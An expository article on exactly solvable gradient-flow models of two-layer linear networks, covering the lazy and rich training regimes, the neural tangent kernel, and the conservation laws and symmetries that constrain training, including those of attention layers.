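# Exactly solvable models of gradient-descent dynamics and what they show about feature learning

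## Gradient descent, gradient flow and feature learning

An exactly solvable model of gradient-descent dynamics is a neural network simple enough that a formula gives its weights at every moment of training. Networks of practical size have no such formula, so engineers who want to know what another starting point would have done have to run the training again. For a few very small networks, theorists can solve the equations of training on paper, and the solution shows how the outcome depends on the size of the starting weights, the number of units or the learning speed of each layer. Much later work builds on the solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013).

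Recent interest in these models is mostly in feature learning. A network turns its input into intermediate quantities, called features, and computes its answer from them. In some training runs the features adapt to the task. In others they stay close to their random initial values, and the network fits the data by combining them differently. A solvable model can contain both kinds of run and show what separates them. Researchers disagree about how far these lessons apply to large networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such models to the hydrogen atom in physics, a special case that gives intuition about much else.

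### From steps to flow

The weights of a network are the adjustable numbers in the computation that takes an input x to an output f(x). Training compares that output with a target y on each example in a dataset. The squared-error loss is

L = ½ × average of |y − f(x)|²

and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill on it: w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

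The model f(x) = w x has a single weight. If the average of x² over the data is 1 and the average of x y is 2, the derivative of the loss is w − 2, so each gradient-descent step of size η adds η(2 − w) to the weight. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542, and so on towards 2, reaching 1.303 after ten steps. A hundred steps with η = 0.01 from the same start bring it to 1.268. If time is t = η × (number of steps), both runs end at t = 1, and as η shrinks further the weight at t = 1 approaches 1.264.

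Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, where the update rule becomes a differential equation. For the loss (w − 2)²/2, the equation is dw/dt = 2 − w, and starting from w(0) = 0 gives w(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t)). Nearly all the exact solutions in this field are for gradient flow, because differential equations are usually easier to solve than recursions. Real training takes finite steps, often on random subsets of the data, so gradient flow only approximates it.

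### The linear network

The standard object of study is the two-layer linear network

f(x) = U V^T x

with d inputs, h hidden units and k outputs. V has d rows and h columns; each column holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and V^T x lists the values of the hidden units for the input x. U has k rows and h columns and combines the hidden values into outputs. The number h is the width. What sets this network apart from a practical one is that it has no activation function, the nonlinear operation that a practical network applies to each hidden value.

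The product U V^T is a single k-by-d matrix, so the network can compute only linear functions of x, no matter how many layers it has. Saxe and colleagues concede that such a network will do poorly on complex real-world problems.

Its training is another matter. The output depends on products of weights, so doubling every weight quadruples the output. Write C for the average of x x^T over the data and M for the average of y x^T. Gradient flow then gives

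dU/dt = (M − U V^T C) V
dV/dt = (M − U V^T C)^T U

The bracket, which is the same in both equations, measures what the network still has to learn. Each layer's rate of change also has the other layer's weights as a factor. Multiplying out gives products of three weights, so the equations are nonlinear in the weights even though f is linear in x.

If U and V are both zero, their rates of change are also zero, so the network never learns, even if its loss is large. If they are small, each layer learns slowly because the other is small, and they speed each other up as they grow. The loss therefore stays on a plateau and then falls quickly, whereas the one-weight model above learns fastest at the start. Saxe and colleagues point out that simulations of nonlinear networks show the same plateaus and sudden drops, which is the main reason to take linear networks seriously. The equations also have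 conserved quantities, combinations of the weights that keep their starting value throughout training, and most of the solutions depend on them.

### Input covariance and white inputs

The two equations depend on the data only through M and C. If the inputs have mean zero, C is their covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the input components, and its other entries measure how pairs of components vary together.

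Suppose the input has two components and the data consist of the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. Each component has variance 1. The product of the two components is +1 for half the points and −1 for the other half, so it averages to zero. C is the identity matrix, and inputs of this kind are white. Now let (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 40% of the data and the other two points 10% each. The variances are still 1, but the product now averages 0.6:

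C = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]

These inputs are correlated, with variance 1.6 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.4 along (1, −1). Whitening, a common preprocessing step, divides the component along each direction by the square root of its variance.

With white inputs, C drops out of the equations and the bracket becomes M − U V^T, the difference between the target matrix and the network's own. With correlated inputs, C remains between the two layers in the equations and mixes the directions the network is learning, so most exact solutions start by assuming white inputs. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024), which gives one of the most general solutions for wide networks, lists white inputs as its first assumption. The problem disappears when all the inputs lie on one line, because a single number can always be rescaled to variance 1.

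### The neural tangent kernel

To say whether features change during training, one needs something to measure. The usual choice is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In words, K(x, x') measures how strongly a training step on the input x' changes the output at the input x. For a network with one output,

K(x, x') = sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x')/∂w)

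A gradient step on a training example x' moves each weight in proportion to ∂f(x')/∂w, and the output at x responds to each weight's change in proportion to ∂f(x)/∂w. Summing the product of these derivatives over the weights gives K(x, x'). Under gradient flow, the output at x therefore changes at a rate equal to the average, over training examples x', of K(x, x') times the remaining error at x'.

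In the one-weight model K(x, x') = x x', whatever the value of w. In a linear network with a single output, where U shrinks to a row of weights u, the kernel is

K(x, x') = |u|² (x · x') + (V^T x) · (V^T x')

and this does depend on the weights. The second term is the dot product of the hidden values for x and the hidden values for x'. When training changes how the hidden units respond to the data, it changes this term, and that is how the NTK registers a change in the network's internal representation.

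### Two regimes

In the kernel regime, also called lazy, the NTK stays nearly constant during training, so the equation for the output is linear, as in the one-weight model, and the errors shrink exponentially. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the NTK changes substantially. Simon and colleagues distinguish two simplifications that are easy to confuse. A linear network is linear in the data but not in its weights, while a network in the kernel regime behaves as if it were linear in its weights, though it may be highly nonlinear in the data.

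The regimes are the ends of a spectrum, and a common measure of where a training run falls on it is the kernel distance, which Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. Let K_0 and K_t be the tables of NTK values for all pairs of training inputs, at the start and at time t. Then

S = 1 − ⟨K_0, K_t⟩ / (|K_0| |K_t|)

where ⟨K_0, K_t⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up, and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, take S near 0 as the mark of the kernel regime and S well above 0, up to a maximum of 1, as the mark of feature learning.

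S can stay far from 1 even when a hidden unit's incoming weights turn through a right angle. In one example, a network has a single hidden unit with incoming weights v and outgoing weight u, and is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0. It starts from u = 0.1 and v = (0, 0.1), so the hidden unit responds only to the useless second component. Gradient flow ends at u = 1 and v = (1, 0). The diagonal entries of the kernel table change from 0.01 and 0.02 to 2 and 1, and the other entries are zero throughout. S is only 0.2 because the term |u|² (x · x') is always present and contributes equally in all input directions.

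If training starts from v = (0.1, 0) instead, the hidden unit already points in the right direction and only grows. The kernel grows a hundredfold, with its diagonal entries going from 0.02 and 0.01 to 2 and 1, but S is exactly 0 because it does not measure changes in overall size. A low S therefore shows that a run was lazy only if the size of the kernel also held steady.

### What puts a network in one regime or the other

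Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling of the weights, the NTK of a network converges to a fixed kernel as its hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays there throughout training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which coined the term "lazy training", traced the effect to scale rather than width. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to change the output by a given amount. The derivatives of the output hardly change over such a short distance, so the NTK, which is computed from them, stays nearly constant.

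Width has the same effect because of the normalization that usually comes with it. A network that sums the contributions of m hidden units and multiplies by 1/√m becomes lazy as m grows, while one that multiplies by 1/m need not. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes the choice as a single adjustable setting that runs from lazy to rich. The vector of hidden values in a layer of width n has norm of order √n. At the lazy end, training changes this vector by an amount that does not grow with n, which is negligible in a wide network. At the rich end, the change is itself of order √n.

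### Why the difference matters for what a network learns

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) train a linear model with d coefficients, each the difference of two squared weights. They use fewer examples than coefficients, so many settings fit the data perfectly. All the weights start at the same size α, and with the same model, data and loss, the fit that gradient flow reaches depends on α. When α is large, gradient flow ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When α is very small, it approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most coefficients to zero. If only r of the d coefficients matter, training needs on the order of r log d examples when α is small and on the order of d when α is large.

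Evidence from practical networks supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and in the lazy regime. Test accuracy was 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training for VGG-11, and 91.0% and 56.7% for ResNet. I would not attribute the whole gap to missing features, because the lazy versions also fit their training data poorly, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4% test accuracy. Fort and colleagues tested the kernel more directly by training an image network normally for a time, freezing the NTK it had reached, and continuing training with that fixed kernel. Within three or four passes through the data, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one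 by a factor of three.

A change in the kernel does not guarantee good features. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of S to measure the change in the NTK for networks trained on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. The measure did not distinguish the two cases for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. It did at first on a synthetic task, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and left the test error largely unchanged. They conclude that such measures capture the strength of feature learning but not its quality. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found experimentally that strong feature learning can even do harm, by making a network forget more of an old task when the training data switch to a new one.

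### What counts as an exact solution

An exact solution is a closed formula for the weights, or for the network function, at every time t, valid for a stated class of starting points. Saxe and colleagues solved the linear network for starting points where the layers already line up with the patterns in M. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, call such results particular solutions. Their own general solution holds for any starting point and any width, but it requires all inputs to lie on one line.

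Exact formulas for the whole training path also exist in the kernel regime. For infinitely wide networks with squared-error loss, Jacot and colleagues give one in which each component of the error decays exponentially at its own fixed rate. Because the kernel stays fixed during training, this formula cannot describe feature learning.

Other results describe only the endpoint of training. For every starting size α, the formula of Woodworth and colleagues gives the final coefficients as the perfect fit that minimizes a certain penalty, provided training reaches a perfect fit. The formula has no time variable, so it can't be used to find how long training takes or in what order the coefficients grow.

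A convergence bound is weaker still. Chizat and colleagues show that, for squared error and a large enough output scale, the error at time t is at most the initial error times exp(−σ²t/4), where σ must be positive and is computed from the network's derivatives at the start of training. The bound guarantees that training succeeds and limits how long it can take, but the actual error may be far lower, and very different paths through weight space can satisfy the same bound.

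## The smallest solvable model: one input and one hidden unit

With one input, one hidden unit and one output, the matrices U and V of the two-layer linear network shrink to two numbers, and the network is

f(x) = u w x

where w is the weight into the hidden unit and u the weight out of it. Suppose the input has mean zero and variance 1, and let s, a positive number, be the average of x y over the data. Up to a constant that depends only on the data, the squared-error loss is then

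L = ½ (s − uw)²

Training has to bring the product uw to s. Many pairs of weights do this. For s = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all give a perfect fit. We can work out by hand which pair gradient flow reaches and how long it takes.

### One equation instead of two

Differentiating the loss with respect to each weight gives

du/dt = w (s − uw)
dw/dt = u (s − uw)

Each weight changes at a rate equal to the remaining error times the other weight. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this mutual influence "dynamical feedback", and it causes the model's unusual behavior.

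Multiply the first equation by 2u and the second by 2w. Both right-hand sides become 2uw(s − uw), so u² and w² change at the same rate, and their difference

c = u² − w²

keeps its starting value throughout training. This is the imbalance of the two layers. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, note that c stays constant for any dataset. Other data would change only the factor that the two equations share, and that factor cancels. Larger networks have more conserved quantities of this kind.

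Now let m = uw, the network's current answer to the question of what s is. By the product rule, dm/dt = (u² + w²)(s − m). Since (u² + w²)² = (u² − w²)² + 4u²w², the sum of squares depends only on c and m, and

dm/dt = sqrt(c² + 4m²) (s − m)

The two weights have dropped out, leaving one equation for one unknown. The square root is the size of the network's NTK, which is K x x' with K = u² + w² = sqrt(c² + 4m²). The output approaches the target at a speed of K times the remaining error, and K changes as the output moves.

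### Trajectories along hyperbolas

In the plane with axes u and w, a training run stays on the curve u² − w² = c where it starts. This curve is a hyperbola for nonzero c and the pair of diagonal lines w = u and w = −u for c = 0. The perfect fits, where uw = s, form another hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Saxe and colleagues drew this picture in 2013, showing the weights moving along their own hyperbola until they meet the curve of perfect fits.

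When c is not zero, each branch of the conserved hyperbola crosses the curve of perfect fits exactly once, so the endpoint follows from the start without any need to solve for the path:

u² = ½ (c + sqrt(c² + 4s²)),  w = s/u

with u taking the sign of the starting value of u + w. Both *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, and Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, derive this formula by solving uw = s and u² − w² = c together.

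The origin, where neither weight moves, is a saddle point. Near it, the flow pushes the weights outwards along the line w = u and pulls them inwards along w = −u. A run that starts exactly on w = −u converges to the origin and learns nothing. A run that starts near this line first moves towards the origin and then turns away, which slows learning. With s = 1, a run from u = 0.1 and w = −0.09 reaches half the target at t = 5.29, while a run from u = w = 0.1 reaches it at t = 2.30.

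### A balanced start

If the two weights start out equal, c is zero and K = 2m. The equation becomes dm/dt = 2m(s − m), the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Its solution, for a starting value m₀ between 0 and s, is

m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

and m reaches half the target at t = ln(s/m₀ − 1)/(2s).

With s = 1 and u = w = 0.1 initially, m₀ = 0.01. The product reaches 0.1 at t = 1.20, 0.5 at t = 2.30 and 0.9 at t = 3.40. The loss falls from 0.490 to 0.405 by t = 1.20 and to 0.005 by t = 3.40. Both weights converge to 1, and the NTK grows a hundredfold, from K = 0.02 to K = 2. Judged by this change in the NTK, the run is deep in the feature-learning regime.

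The weights grow even while the loss is on its plateau. Early in training m grows by a nearly constant factor per unit of time, and by t = 1.20 it has grown tenfold from 0.01. This makes little difference to the loss, which depends on the distance from m to 1. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but do not slow the rise that follows. Starting from u = w = 0.01, m reaches half its target at t = 4.61, but it still takes 2.20 units of time to climb from 0.1 to 0.9.

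The model also learns larger targets faster. Starting from u = w = 0.1, it gets halfway to a target of 2 at t = 1.32 and halfway to a target of 0.5 at t = 3.89. Saxe and colleagues derived that, in general, learning time is inversely proportional to the target s, apart from a logarithm that depends on the starting weights.

### An unbalanced start

When c is not zero, the square root stays in the equation, and a substitution has to remove it. Define θ by

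2m = |c| sinh θ

where sinh θ = (e^θ − e^(−θ))/2. The square root becomes |c| cosh θ, with cosh θ = (e^θ + e^(−θ))/2. The same factor appears on the left when m is differentiated, and after cancelling it one finds

dθ/dt = 2s − |c| sinh θ

Writing z = e^θ turns this into

dz/dt = −½|c| z² + 2s z + ½|c|

This is a Riccati equation, a differential equation quadratic in the unknown, and its coefficients do not change with time. The right-hand side is zero at two values of z,

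z₊ = (2s + R)/|c| and z₋ = (2s − R)/|c|, with R = sqrt(c² + 4s²)

The ratio r = (z − z₊)/(z − z₋) obeys the linear equation dr/dt = −R r, so it decays as r(t) = r(0) e^(−Rt). Solving for z gives

z(t) = (z₊ − r(t) z₋) / (1 − r(t))

The weights also follow from z. Adding and subtracting the formulas for 2uw and u² + w² gives (u + w)² = |c| z and (u − w)² = |c|/z. Training multiplies u + w by some factor and divides u − w by the same factor, so their product, c, stays constant.

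Two published versions of this solution each contain a factor-of-two error. Saxe and colleagues, who used the same substitution, print s instead of 2s in the equation for θ. Nam and colleagues solve an equivalent Riccati equation for any number of hidden units, but the exponent in their result is twice as large as it should be. For a balanced start the exponent is 4s, while the logistic formula earlier in their paper has the correct 2s.

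Starting from u = 2 and w = 0, again with s = 1, gives c = 4 and R = 4.47, and z moves only from 1 to 1.618. The product m reaches half the target at t = 0.171, with no plateau. The run ends at u = 2.058 and w = 0.486, and K goes from 4 to 4.47. If K had stayed at 4, the product would have followed 1 − e^(−4t). The true curve stays within 0.013 of this, so the run is in the kernel regime to a good approximation.

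The small weight, w, does nearly all the learning. It changes at a rate proportional to u, which is large, while u changes at a rate proportional to w, which is at most 0.486. The hidden unit's value, w x, goes from zero to 0.486 x, so the representation is not frozen. The NTK changes little because w² adds only 0.24 to a sum that starts at 4. If training instead starts from u = 0 and w = 2, the hidden value barely changes and the outgoing weight does the learning, yet K follows the same path. In this model, the label "kernel regime" therefore describes how the output evolves but not which layer learned.

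### From one regime to the other

The formula for K covers both runs and everything between them. Over a full training run, K grows or shrinks by the factor

sqrt((c² + 4s²) / (c² + 4m₀²))

which is close to 1 when the imbalance is large compared with the target. For s = 1 and w = 0 at the start, the factor is 1.12 from u = 2, 2.24 from u = 1 and 200 from u = 0.1. No sharp boundary separates the regimes. The factor is also close to 1 when the starting output is already near the target, even if the layers are perfectly balanced. From u = w = 0.95, K rises only from 1.81 to 2.

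The rate R also shows this transition, since R² = 4s² + c², where 4s² comes from the target and c² from the starting weights. Xu and Ziyin found this split for linear networks of any width trained on one-dimensional inputs, and they attribute the target's term to feature learning and the other to kernel learning. The target's term makes up all of R² in the balanced run and a fifth of it in the run from u = 2.

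The NTK can change substantially during training even when the learning curve has no plateau. The speed of m can increase during training only if 4m(s − m) exceeds c² + 4m² at some point, which requires |c| < s/√2, or about 0.71 s. With s = 1, a run starting from u = 1 and w = 0 has c = 1, so the speed of m decreases from the start, even though the NTK more than doubles. A learning curve without a plateau is therefore weak evidence that a network stayed in the kernel regime.

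The kernel distance S is zero in both runs because, with a single input, the NTK can change only in overall size. The hidden unit has no more useful input to shift its weight towards, so feature learning in this model consists only of growth in the NTK.

### Comparison with a one-layer model

The one-weight model, f(x) = a x, can represent exactly the same functions, and from a = 0 gradient flow gives a = s(1 − e^(−t)). For s = 1, the three runs compare as follows:

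| Time t | Two layers, from u = w = 0.1 | Two layers, from u = 2, w = 0 | One layer, from a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.877 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The entries are the values of uw or a, whose target is 1.

A one-layer linear model cannot produce a plateau followed by a rapid drop in loss, however many inputs it has. Under gradient flow, its loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, plus a constant if the fit is imperfect, and such a sum falls fastest at the start. With one input, the model takes time ln 2, or about 0.69, to get halfway from zero to any target, weak or strong.

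It cannot show both regimes either, because its NTK never changes.

The one-layer and two-layer models differ less clearly in how the endpoint depends on the starting weights. With one input, the one-layer model always ends at a = s, but with more inputs than examples it too has many perfect fits, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches. In the two-layer scalar model, all the endpoints compute the same function, s x. They can differ in the final K, which is sqrt(c² + 4s²) and is smallest, at 2s, for a balanced start. If the target then shifts a little, a network with a larger K follows it faster. K is also the curvature of the loss at the endpoint, in the one direction in which the loss is not flat, so it limits the size of the training step. In the model that Woodworth and colleagues studied, by contrast, the starting weights change the learned function.

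## Conservation laws: definition, origin and number

Each conserved quantity of a network, such as the imbalance u² − w² in the scalar model, limits which weights training can reach from a given starting point. It therefore matters whether a network has conserved quantities beyond the known ones.

### Definition and test

Marcotte and colleagues define a conservation law of an architecture as a function H of the weights that stays constant along gradient flow from every starting point and on every dataset. Requiring this on every dataset excludes quantities that are constant only because of particular data. For example, if the second input component is zero in every training example, the weights attached to it never move, but on other data they would. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) defend this strict definition in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* because it isolates what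 the architecture and the training rule impose by themselves. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, by Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), gives a separate theory of constants that come from a symmetry of the data.

The definition leads to a simple test. Write θ for the list of all weights. Gradient flow moves them by dθ/dt = −∇L, so the chain rule gives

dH/dt = −∇H · ∇L

H is therefore a conservation law exactly when its gradient is orthogonal, at every point in parameter space, to every loss gradient that some dataset could produce. The loss of a dataset is an average over examples, so checking single examples is enough. For squared error, the loss gradient on one example is the sum of the gradients of the network's outputs, each multiplied by that output's error. The target y can be chosen freely, so the errors can take any values. H is then conserved exactly when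 ∇H is orthogonal to the gradient of every output, for every input x.

The scalar model satisfies this condition because the gradient of its output, x(w, u), is orthogonal to (2u, −2w), the gradient of u² − w².

### Two-layer linear and ReLU networks

For the two-layer linear network, let E stand for the bracket M − U V^T C, so that dU/dt = E V and dV/dt = E^T U. By the product rule,

d(U^T U)/dt = V^T E^T U + U^T E V
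d(V^T V)/dt = U^T E V + V^T E^T U

The right-hand sides are equal, so U^T U − V^T V is constant. The derivation uses no property of E, so it also holds for correlated inputs and for other losses, which only replace E with a different matrix.

If u_i denotes the outgoing weights of hidden unit i and v_i its incoming weights, the entry of the conserved matrix in row i and column j is u_i · u_j − v_i · v_j. Each diagonal entry, |u_i|² − |v_i|², is the imbalance of a single unit. Each off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two units' outgoing weights minus the overlap between their incoming weights. The matrix is symmetric, so it has h(h + 1)/2 different entries.

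With the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative hidden values by zero, only the diagonal entries stay constant. Take one example x with error vector e = y − f(x). If v_i · x is positive, the unit is active, and

du_i/dt = (v_i · x) e
dv_i/dt = (u_i · e) x

When unit i is active, |u_i|² and |v_i|² both change at the rate 2 (u_i · e)(v_i · x). When it is inactive, neither changes. The difference |u_i|² − |v_i|² therefore stays constant.

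Suppose x activates unit 1 but not unit 2. The overlap u_1 · u_2 changes at the rate (v_1 · x)(u_2 · e), while v_1 · v_2 changes at the rate (u_1 · e)(v_2 · x). These rates generally differ, so the off-diagonal entry is not conserved. Only the diagonal entries are, so a two-layer ReLU network has one law of this form for each hidden unit.

### Independent laws and Lie brackets

If H is a conservation law, so are H² and 3H + 1, but these add no new constraint. Marcotte and colleagues call a set of laws independent if their gradients are linearly independent at every point. A network with D weights whose possible loss gradients span r dimensions has at most D − r independent laws, because the gradients of the laws must be orthogonal to all of those loss gradients.

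The true number can be smaller, as a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows. Let u hold the two outgoing weights, a the two weights from the first input and b the two weights from the second, so that

f(x) = (u · a) x_1 + (u · b) x_2

A training example with x = (1, 0) and a target above the current output moves the six weights (u, a, b) in the direction (a, u, 0), so u moves along a, a moves along u, and b does not move. The input (0, 1) gives the direction (b, 0, u). Every other dataset gives a combination of these two directions, so the bound allows four laws, but there are only three.

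The reason is that a conservation law has to hold for each dataset, and so it also has to hold when the dataset changes during training. A car cannot roll sideways, yet a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by going back and forth with the wheels turned. Something similar happens to the weights. Start from u = (1, 0), a = (0, 0) and b = (0, 1). At this point every dataset moves a along u, which changes only its first component. Now train in four stages, each lasting 0.1 units of time with the error held at size 1:

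1. raise the output on (1, 0);
2. raise the output on (0, 1);
3. lower the output on (1, 0);
4. lower the output on (0, 1).

The weights do not return to their starting point. The vector a ends at about (−0.0005, −0.0100), while u and b return to within about 0.0005 of their starting values. The vector a moves mainly at right angles to the only direction in which it could move at the start. Each stage was gradient flow on some dataset, so every conservation law has the same value at the end as at the beginning, and its gradient must therefore be orthogonal to this third direction as well.

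For short stages of length s, the displacement is, up to sign, s² times the Lie bracket of the two directions. If χ_1 and χ_2 are the directions as functions of the weights, and ∂χ is the table of partial derivatives of χ, the bracket is

[χ_1, χ_2] = (∂χ_1) χ_2 − (∂χ_2) χ_1

In the example, it equals (0, b, −a). Together with the original two directions, it spans three dimensions, which leaves 6 − 3 = 3 conservation laws.

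With a single hidden unit, u, a and b are numbers, and the bracket (0, b, −a) equals b/u times the first direction minus a/u times the second. The bracket therefore adds no new direction, so the bound is exact and there is 3 − 2 = 1 conservation law, which keeps u² − a² − b² constant.

Marcotte and colleagues proved a general rule for counting independent conservation laws. It starts with all the directions that loss gradients can have and repeatedly adds their Lie brackets until no new direction appears. If the resulting space has the same dimension at all nearby points, the number of independent laws is D, the number of parameters, minus that dimension. The proof uses Frobenius's theorem on which families of directions confine motion to a surface.

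### The count for two-layer linear networks

In a two-layer linear network, the directions are linear in the weights and one round of brackets is enough. The new directions are rotations that mix the rows of V with each other or the rows of U with each other. In the example, (0, b, −a) rotates a and b, which are the two rows of V. Marcotte and colleagues counted the dimensions that remain and found the number of independent laws to be

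rk (2h + 1 − rk) / 2

where rk is the rank of the matrix (U; V), which stacks U on top of V and so has k + d rows and h columns. The formula requires this matrix to have full rank, so rk is the smaller of k + d and h.

They also counted how many entries of U^T U − V^T V are independent and got the same number. This gives the completeness result that, near any point of full rank, every conservation law of a two-layer linear network is a function of these entries.

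With one input, one output and three hidden units, the stacked matrix is 2 by 3, so rk is 2 and the number of independent laws is 2 × (6 + 1 − 2)/2 = 5. The conserved 3-by-3 matrix has six different entries, but they depend on one another because the matrix is built from only two vectors and so has determinant zero. Since there are six weights and five laws, training on any dataset can only move the weights one way or the other along a single curve. With two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, rk is again 2, but there are only 2 × (4 + 1 − 2)/2 = 3 independent laws, so the eight weights can move in five dimensions.

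| Inputs d | Outputs k | Hidden units h | Weights | rk | Laws | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 | 5,050 | 14,950 |

A ReLU network of the size in the last row has only 100 laws. Marcotte and colleagues proved that the per-unit laws are the complete list for two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms. The brackets add no directions in this case, so the simple bound gives the right number.

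The full-rank condition excludes some important starting points. At a balanced start, U^T U = V^T V, so U and V send the same combinations of hidden units to zero. The stacked matrix then has the same rank as U, which is at most the smaller of d and k. If the network has more hidden units than that, the stacked matrix does not have full rank and the count does not apply, although the laws still hold.

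Completeness also holds only locally. In the scalar model, a training run stays on one branch of its hyperbola, so the function that equals (u² − w²)² where u is greater than |w|, and zero elsewhere, is a smooth conservation law. It is not a function of u² − w² alone.

### Symmetries and Noether's theorem

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that for a broad class of physical systems, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved if the laws of motion don't change over time. Neural networks also have continuous symmetries. Multiplying the incoming weights of a linear or ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The conserved imbalance looks like the quantity that corresponds to this symmetry.

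Noether's theorem applies to systems whose motion follows from a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity whose integral over time the true path minimizes. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian, since its equation prescribes the velocity directly, so the theorem does not apply. They instead relate symmetries to conservation laws through the loss gradients. A symmetry moves the weights in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged, so this direction is orthogonal to every loss gradient, as is the gradient of any conserved quantity. A symmetry therefore yields a conservation law if its direction, as a function of the weights, is the gradient of some function.

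Rescaling passes this test because it moves the two weights of the scalar model in the direction (u, −w), which is the gradient of ½(u² − w²). If a unit raises its input to the power r, multiplying its incoming weights v by λ requires dividing its outgoing weights u by λ^r. The direction is then (v, −r u), and the conserved quantity is |v|² − r |u|².

The scalar function f(x) = w_1 e^(2w_2) x stays the same if we add g to w_2 and multiply w_1 by e^(−2g). This symmetry, which is not a rescaling, moves the weights in the direction (−2w_1, 1). That direction is the gradient of w_2 − w_1², so w_2 − w_1² stays constant. Nguyen and Montúfar use this example to show that earlier adaptations of Noether's theorem to neural networks were too narrow, because the quantity given by those adaptations is not constant here.

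Their main example is the linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. For any invertible 2-by-2 matrix S, replacing U by U S and V by V (S⁻¹)^T leaves the product U V^T unchanged. S has four free entries, which give four independent symmetries:

- a rescaling of the first hidden unit;
- a rescaling of the second hidden unit;
- a mixing of the two units that stretches one combination of them and shrinks another;
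- a rotation of the two units into each other.

The conserved matrix U^T U − V^T V has three independent entries, which correspond to the two rescalings and the stretching mix. The completeness result rules out a fourth independent conservation law.

The rotation yields no conservation law because its direction is not the gradient of any function. If it were the gradient of a function H, H would increase throughout the rotation. But a full turn returns the weights to where they started, so H would also have to return to its old value. This contradiction does not arise for the rescalings and the stretching mix, which never bring the weights back. Derivatives give a second proof. A rotation moves a pair of weights (p, q) in the direction (−q, p). For a gradient, the derivative of the first component with respect to q would have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to p, but they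 are −1 and 1.

Nguyen and Montúfar also proved a general formula for the gap. If loss gradients span r dimensions, and r′ once the brackets are included, then there are locally D − r independent symmetries and D − r′ independent laws, a gap of r′ − r. In the 2-by-2 network, r is 4 and r′ is 5. The linear network with 100 inputs, hidden units and outputs has 10,000 symmetries and 5,050 laws. Wherever a gap exists, unlike in the scalar model, the laws do not determine which minimum gradient flow reaches, and this matters for which networks have exact solutions.

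Conversely, each conservation law generates a symmetry of the loss, at least for small movements, because moving the parameters along the gradient of the conserved quantity leaves every possible loss unchanged.

### Attention, feed-forward and softmax layers

The linear law also holds in any network where two weight matrices A and B appear only through their product A B. The matrix A^T A − B B^T then stays constant, whatever the rest of the network looks like. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this using only the symmetry at that one connection, and notes that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes this difference shrink exponentially.

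Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, contain two such pairs. Scores between positions depend on the query matrix Q and the key matrix K only through Q K^T. The value and output matrices, which carry the content, also enter only as a product. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* that Q^T Q − K^T K and its counterpart for the value and output matrices give all the conservation laws of a single attention head.

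The 2025 paper left completeness open for layers that add up the outputs of several heads, as practical layers do. Tran and colleagues published a proof in 2026, but Nguyen and Montúfar found that it skips the step of showing that every solution of the equations it derives is locally a function of the known laws. Their own proof holds where all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product Q K^T. It also covers grouped-query attention, a more efficient variant in which several query matrices share one key matrix. In that case, the conserved quantity is the sum of the Q^T Q matrices minus K^T K.

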